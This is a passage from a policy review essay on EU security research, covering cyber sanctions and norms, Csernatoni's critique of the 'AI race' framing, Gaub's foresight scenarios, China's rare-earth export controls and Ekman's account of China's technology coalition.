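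The EU's more recent choices of target are more promising. In March 2026 it listed Emennet Pasargad, an Iranian company, less than two years after the company hacked advertising billboards during the 2024 Paris Olympics, according to Security Affairs' *EU sanctions Chinese and Iranian actors over cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*. In July it listed Media Land, a Russian company that rents out "bulletproof" servers, meaning that it ignores complaints about what its customers do with them. The EU and the United Kingdom acted simultaneously for the first time, according to Zagaris (2026) in *EU Imposes Sanctions on Russia for Cyber-Attacks and Destabilizing Activities*. A hosting company needs customers, suppliers and ways to take payment, so it has more to lose than an intelligence officer. Pawlak and Biersteker had recommended both going after a target's revenue and acting with other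 large economies.

Others also defend the sanctions mainly as a way to establish norms. *Between Strategic Autonomy and International Norm-setting* argues that they may look ineffective as a deterrent, but that the EU can use them to promote its view of responsible conduct. To do so, the EU has to be consistent, and EU Cyber Direct's *EU Cyber Sanctions and Cyber Norms* warns about double standards. Pawlak and Biersteker gave an awkward example. American doctrine allows the US military to disrupt hackers at their source, sometimes through other countries' networks. If it did so through a member state's network without permission, they wrote, the EU might have grounds for sanctions. All 27 member governments would have to agree to impose them, which seems very unlikely.

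### Prevention and defence

In *Cyber conflict uncoded*, an EUISS Brief of April 2020, Pawlak, Eneken Tikk and Mika Kerttunen considered how the EU could help prevent cyberattacks, rather than impose sanctions after the damage. They wanted the EU to make cyber operations part of its ordinary conflict prevention work, which includes early warning, mediation and help for fragile states. States usually hack each other because of an existing dispute, so a diplomat who knows the dispute may see an attack coming before a technician does.

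In the sanctions paper, Pawlak and Biersteker also worried about escalation. They recommended agreements between states to share information and avoid misunderstandings, and informal talks among academics where official contact with Russia, China or Iran was too difficult. They also proposed a general exemption so that emergency teams could exchange technical warnings with colleagues in sanctioned countries. During the 2017 WannaCry attack, the teams had hours to respond, and a licence application would have taken much longer.

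By November 2022, nine months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Pawlak had turned to a military subject. He edited Chaillot Paper 176, *A Language of Power?*, on cyber defence, with François Delerue, a lawyer who had contributed to the sanctions paper and then joined Leiden's team on EU Cyber Direct. Cyber defence remains largely a national task. The EU can pay for research, organise exercises and bring military and civilian specialists together, but it has no cyber force to command. The Commission and the High Representative published their own cyber defence policy the same month, which suggests a shared agenda more than it suggests that either document shaped the other.

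### Csernatoni on defence technology and the AI race

In *The EU's Rise as a Defense Technological Power*, published by Carnegie in August 2021, Csernatoni examined what kind of power the EU was becoming as debate widened from strategic autonomy to technological sovereignty. Strategic autonomy had mostly concerned troops and arms manufacturers. Technological sovereignty added AI, data and computer chips. Because these come largely from civilian companies, the shift gave the Commission a reason to connect its civilian, space and defence programmes.

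That December, in *The EU's Defense Ambitions*, she argued that EU money was helping to create a European "defense technological and industrial complex", a phrase that recalls President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about the power of the American arms industry. She worried that officials and companies were building this system faster than parliaments and the public could scrutinise it.

There is good evidence of the industry's access. In 2015 the Commission convened a group of advisers on EU defence research that included the chief executives of Airbus, BAE Systems and Saab. The group recommended at least €3.5 billion for defence research in the 2021–2027 budget, and the EUISS published its report. But governments later cut the Commission's request for the European Defence Fund by well over a third, which suggests the companies were not in charge.

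Csernatoni's 2023 paper for EU Cyber Direct discussed the governance of new technologies while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The law exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Csernatoni returned to this gap in *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield* (2024), which argued for more European leadership on rules for military AI. Member states wanted the exemption, however, because they regard defence as a national responsibility.

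She makes her fullest case against treating AI as a race in *Myth, Power, and Agency* (2025), an article about AI, geopolitics and war written with Broeders and several other researchers. Talk of a race makes the technology's direction look inevitable, although governments and companies are choosing it. It also flatters the companies by presenting their products as vital to national survival, and makes regulation look like a handicap. A government that believes it is losing will be tempted to buy AI systems before testing them.

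A defender of the race view would reply that the competition is real whatever anyone calls it. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022 to stay ahead, and an army with slower or less accurate systems may lose to one with better ones. Europe would also have little say over the rules if it had to buy everything from the countries it hoped to restrain. Soare's argument about interoperability also supports this view, since allies who fall behind come to depend on the leader.

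This reply is convincing about military systems, where what matters is how they perform against an opponent's, but it is less useful as a guide to policy. A defence minister told to "catch up" still has to decide whether to spend money on models, chips, drones or trained staff, and a country can be ahead in one and far behind in another. A rival's progress also does not make an unreliable weapon safer for the soldiers who use it. Csernatoni is right that the metaphor hides these choices, but she still needs to explain what a government should do if it makes them carefully and its adversary does not.

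### Later work

Csernatoni applied the argument to the EU's own policy in *The EU's AI Power Play*, which Carnegie published in May 2025. Earlier that year the Commission had announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI and dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. She described a turn from precaution towards deregulation and questioned whether looser rules would make Europe more competitive. According to EU Cyber Direct, she also works with an Austrian research centre on "PeaceTech", the use of technology to support peace.

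Pawlak's project at the European University Institute was the Global Initiative on the Future of the Internet, which supports a 2022 declaration by the EU, the United States and some 60 partners in favour of an open internet. According to Carnegie Europe, in 2024 he joined the UN Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, which advises the Secretary-General, and the board of trustees of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. According to EU Cyber Direct, he also founded a consulting company, Digilateral, whose services include advice on cyber diplomacy.

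In his July study *A UN Effect?*, Pawlak (2026) examines how the EU itself puts into practice the eleven voluntary norms for states in cyberspace that all UN members endorsed in 2015. Under these norms, a state should, for example, answer requests for help and not deliberately damage another's critical infrastructure. Pawlak takes the view that agreement alone does little for security. Interface, the think tank that published the study, was his partner in the first phase of EU Cyber Direct under its former name, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung.

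## Florence Gaub on foresight and Alice Ekman on China's technology

Csernatoni objected that talk of an AI race makes one future look inevitable. Gaub had a similar objection to most writing about the future, and she proposed foresight instead. A forecaster predicts the most likely outcome, such as the size of Germany's population in 2030, and can be proved wrong. Someone doing foresight describes several possible futures and works out how each could come about, so that governments can encourage one or prevent another.

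### Global Trends to 2030

Gaub's *Global Trends to 2030* (2019) set out what European decision-makers could and could not change over the following decade. The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), a network in which EU institutions jointly study long-term trends, commissioned the report. Noonan and Ojanen (2019), in *Launch of the new ESPAS foresight report*, describe it as a joint effort of several years. According to the introduction on the European Commission's website, representatives of the Commission, the Parliament's research service, the EU's diplomatic service and the European Investment Bank, among others, took part in a year of consultation and review. The involvement of so many institutions guaranteed the report some readers, although a text they all reviewed is unlikely to criticise any of them.

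Gaub thought most such reports were too gloomy to be useful. She noted that a Google search for "future 2030" found more than 97 million results, with much the same claims about a fragmented and dangerous world. When people hear that a catastrophe is coming and see no manageable way to prevent it, they tend to do nothing. She wanted to give officials something to act on, so she sorted her evidence by how much anyone could still change.

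Mega-trends are already under way, and nobody can do much about them within ten years. Catalysts are visible too, but they move faster and can speed up or slow down other trends, which makes their effects harder to foresee. Human decisions are the least certain and, in Gaub's view, will determine what 2030 is like. She included two scenarios, one in which Europe acts and one in which it doesn't.

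The scheme is useful because it discourages ministers from treating choices as inevitable, but Gaub did not always stick to it. She wrote that Europe would remain outspent on defence even if member states pooled more of their resources, although a defence budget is a decision by her own definition. European governments have raised theirs sharply since 2022, but the forecast has held up because the United States still spends more than all of them together. Gaub also wrote that Europe lagged behind China and the United States on new technologies from AI to quantum computing. That judgement has held up too, and it was a better guide to Europe's position in AI than the article count that Fiott and Lindstrom had published a year earlier.

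Gaub wrote an update in November 2021. In *Choosing Europe's future*, Noonan (2024) presented the next full ESPAS report, which covers ten policy areas up to 2040. Much like Gaub, he described foresight as a way to build a future rather than predict events.

### The scenario volumes

Gaub also edited a series of Chaillot Papers made up of short scenarios, many written by the institute's own analysts. The first, in 2017, dealt with nasty surprises. In one scenario, which the German broadcaster DW reported, the Islamic State hijacks a cruise ship in the Mediterranean.

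EUISS's *What If...?* (2020), subtitled *14 Futures for 2024*, turned to "White Reindeers", its term for welcome developments that the EU could bring about, and recommended ways to achieve them. In it, Fiott imagined a more strategic CSDP, and Pawlak the EU's first civilian cyber mission.

*Conflicts to come* (2020) returned to the subject of war with 15 scenarios for 2030. In one, an analyst from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) imagined how China's infrastructure investments abroad could drag it into a war in the Middle East.

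The last two volumes share the title *What if ... not?*. The January 2021 volume was about the consequences of failing to act. Gaub (2022) examined the consequences of assumptions, which are dangerous because people seldom notice that they hold them. She proposes an "assumptions check", in which planners write down the belief behind a policy, test it against the facts and choose a warning sign that would prompt them to review it. For example, if they believe that summers in Normandy are always cool, they note that this means about 17°C and agree to reconsider after two summers in a row above 20°C.

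Her authors applied the check to some of the EU's more comfortable beliefs. Pawlak asked what would happen if deterrence in cyberspace did not work, and Marie Brethous asked what would happen if the American guarantee of Europe's security did not. Four years later, the institute's Chaillot Paper 190 started from the view that Europeans could no longer rely on that guarantee.

### A rare-earth scenario for 2024

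In the volume on 2024, Gustav Lindstrom asked what would happen if a country restricted access to rare earths. These are 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets that manufacturers need for wind turbines and fighter jets. Because the book was about welcome futures, Europe coped with the restriction in his scenario.

China, which dominates production, did restrict its exports, but it began with other materials. It required export licences for gallium and germanium from August 2023 and for graphite from December 2023, according to Institut Sapiens' *Europe's narrow path towards Critical Raw Materials* (2026). In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It added controls on seven rare earths and on magnets in April 2025, so the scenario's date was wrong by only a few months.

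Lindstrom deserves only modest credit for the premise, because others were already discussing it. *Rare earths in the trade dispute between the US and China*, an article from late 2019, treated export restrictions as a possible sanction. It drew a parallel with the rare-earth crisis of 2010 and 2011, caused by tension between China and Japan, and warned that Europe should be better prepared.

Europe did prepare, but too slowly. Its Critical Raw Materials Act, meant to secure supplies, took effect in May 2024, the year Lindstrom had written about. That December, the institute held a workshop with 33 participants from industry and elsewhere. The EUISS (2025) reported afterwards that the EU's approach was "not producing results fast enough".

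The EU was getting 98% of its rare-earth magnets from China when China imposed its export controls, according to China Observers' *China's rare earths export controls hit EU rearmament*. Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič called the situation "alarming" for manufacturers. Europe's alternatives to Chinese supply are still small. In 2025 Neo Performance Materials, a Canadian company, opened a processing plant in Estonia, and Solvay expanded production at its plant in La Rochelle, France, one of the few outside China that can separate all 17 rare-earth metals. The La Rochelle plant produces roughly 4,000 tonnes a year, about 1.5% of China's output, according to the Atlantic Council's *Europe's rare earth strategy is betting on allies*.

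The restriction happened without the good outcome, even though Europe had had more than five years' notice. While Chinese magnets kept arriving, manufacturers had little reason to pay extra for magnets from elsewhere, and no scenario could change that.

### Whether anyone can score a scenario

Many people who write scenarios would call this comparison unfair. The stated aim of *Europe's Multiple Futures* (2023), a set of scenarios from the German foreign policy think tank DGAP, is to make readers reconsider their ideas rather than to predict specifics. A good warning may also prevent what it warns about and then look like a mistake. The objection applies to successes as well, because anyone who writes 14 stories has a fair chance that one will resemble the news, and it is easy to pick that one out afterwards.

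But a scenario also contains claims about causes, and people can check those. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, says of its own scenarios for 2035 that the exact sequence of events matters less than "the underlying logic". In the rare-earth case the logic was sound, because one country controlled most of the supply and was in a dispute where it could use that control.

In a 2019 Brief, *The benefit of hindsight*, Gaub reviewed what earlier studies of the future had got wrong and found that the pessimistic ones were no more accurate than the others. In her podcast, *What if*, she discussed how each scenario could come about and how likely it was. Such checking only works if the author names a cause clearly enough to be proved wrong, which Ekman did more than most.

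### How technology could build a coalition

Ekman studied what happens when China sells its technology to other governments. In *Towards urban decoupling?*, a May 2020 Brief, she and Cristina de Esperanza Picardo looked at "smart cities", where authorities use networked cameras, sensors and software to manage traffic, services and policing. They argued that the Covid-19 crisis had sped up China's progress and that Beijing was promoting, donating and exporting more of the technology, according to the EUISS. "Decoupling" here means the division of the world's technology into separate systems. Ekman (2020) continued the argument in a French article and dated China's ambition to 2012, when the country made smart cities a national priority.

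*China's blockchain and cryptocurrency ambitions* is a July 2021 Brief about digital money. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers hold at once, and Bitcoin uses one so that no central authority controls payments. China was promoting a more centralised version and launching its own digital currency, according to EUISS's *Technology*. Countries that could pay one another this way would be less vulnerable to American financial sanctions.

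Ekman (2022), in *China and the battle of coalitions*, placed technology within a broader account of Chinese diplomacy. China rejects formal alliances. Its only alliance treaty still in force is its 1961 treaty with North Korea, and it is not ready to promise other partners military help. It wants diplomatic support, or at least silence, from its "circle of friends" on matters such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and Xinjiang. It could often count on more than 50 countries at the UN.

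Buying Chinese technology is one way for a country to join the circle. A government buys a Chinese telephone network or surveillance system, often because it is cheap. It then usually needs Chinese parts, training and software to keep the system running, and adopts Chinese technical standards with them. Ekman wrote that a technology partner may then become a security partner by buying equipment with military uses. Authoritarian governments are more likely to buy surveillance tools, and they tend to share China's opposition to regime change. If democracies agree on standards among themselves at the same time, the two groups' networks diverge.

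It is doubtful that buying Chinese technology makes a country friendlier to China. If authoritarian governments already agree with China, their votes at the UN may be unrelated to the Chinese cameras they bought. Soare's figure for NATO members with Chinese surveillance technology also counts against a strong version of the argument, because those countries bought the equipment and stayed in the alliance.

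Ekman wanted the EU to compete for the countries in between. It could use Global Gateway, its programme for infrastructure abroad, to offer them telecommunications networks that work with other suppliers' equipment. She thought the EU would also need much more active diplomacy towards governments that Europeans do not regard as "like-minded".

### The coalition in 2025 and 2026

In her chapter of the January 2022 scenario volume, Ekman had already imagined where this might lead. She wanted to test the assumption that China and Russia had made only a marriage of convenience. In her scenario, by 2027 the two countries hold a yearly "Summit for Sovereignty". More than 60 heads of state attend, and friendly governments can sign up for training in city surveillance. China and Russia have linked their satellite navigation systems for military use and are developing helicopters and submarines together.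 Western governments respond by making their own technology more compatible, and the world ends up with two incompatible types of network.

She was right that the relationship between China and Russia would last. In a commentary written before the G7 summit of June 2026, the EUISS judged that it had deepened considerably and survived Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. China has sold Russia components with military uses, and the two countries successfully pushed for the BRICS group of emerging economies to expand in 2023.

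Why the partnership lasted is harder to establish. Ekman emphasised shared hostility to the United States and to Western ideas of government. But Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks after her chapter appeared, and sanctions left it with few other large customers and suppliers, so it also had a strong practical reason to stay close to China. The partnership still has limits. When Putin visited China in 2026, the two governments again reached no final agreement on Power of Siberia 2, a planned gas pipeline.

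There is less evidence that the world's technology has split in two. The EUISS commentary lists Huawei's 5G networks, work on 6G, Chinese AI services and new cross-border payment systems as parts of a China-led order. All of these exist, but Huawei and its European rivals build 5G equipment to the same international standards, so a country that buys from Huawei has not left the Western system in any technical sense. Many governments deal with both sides, and the commentary describes the divide as "far from absolute".

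Ekman has said much the same about raw materials. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in October 2025, she told Radio France that the world was in "a period of transition" in which strong interdependencies remained and both countries could still use them as leverage, according to the EUISS. Trade in rare earths is an example of this interdependence. In 2024 China took about three-quarters of American exports of rare-earth compounds, which Chinese manufacturers need for electric vehicles and electronics, according to IEP@BU's *The Case for Setting Up an EU Critical Minerals Stockpile*.

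Beijing also let exports of most controlled materials rise again in late 2025, though not to their earlier levels, according to the institute's summary of Teer's work. A complete cut-off would have led buyers to search all-out for other suppliers. China's leverage depends on foreigners continuing to buy, which gives it a reason to delay the separation that Ekman imagined. This delay is consistent with her "period of transition", but without an end date it is difficult to say what would prove her wrong.

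Another view is that China deals with countries one at a time instead of building a coalition, rewarding some and punishing others, and that it gets compliance rather than loyalty. After Australia banned Huawei from its networks and supported an investigation into the origins of Covid-19, China imposed stiff tariffs on Australian goods. Australia later joined AUKUS, a security pact with the United States and the United Kingdom.

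According to the EUISS commentary, China's many diplomatic initiatives are meant to bring governments together, even if they may look like window-dressing, and an informal coalition needs no treaty. This is reasonable up to a point, and North Korean soldiers have fought for Russia. But North Korea, Iran and Russia are a much smaller group than the 50 or more governments that have voted with China, most of which have risked very little on its behalf. The word "coalition" seems fair for the smaller group but generous when applied to the others.

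### Later work

Gaub has since turned to a wider public and to fiction. Her book *Zukunft: Eine Bedienungsanleitung* (2023), whose title means "The Future: A User's Manual", was a bestseller. At the NATO Defense College she has published *NATO 2099*, as both a science fiction anthology and a graphic novel. Fiction suits her argument in *Global Trends to 2030* that people act on a trend once they can picture what it means for them. She has also returned to the older scenario format with *What if…? 12 Dragon King scenarios for 2028*. A "dragon king" is an extreme event that, unlike a "black swan", may give some warning.

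In November 2022, Ekman published *Dernier vol pour Pékin* ("Last Flight to Beijing"), a book on how China enlarges its circle of friends. She also comments on colleagues' drafts at the institute, including Teer's Chaillot Paper on raw materials, in which he thanks her (EUISS, 2026). Before Trump's visit to Beijing in 2026, she told Radio France that China hopes to overtake the United States in every sector by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. According to the EUISS, she said China needs a coalition to do this, particularly with Russia.
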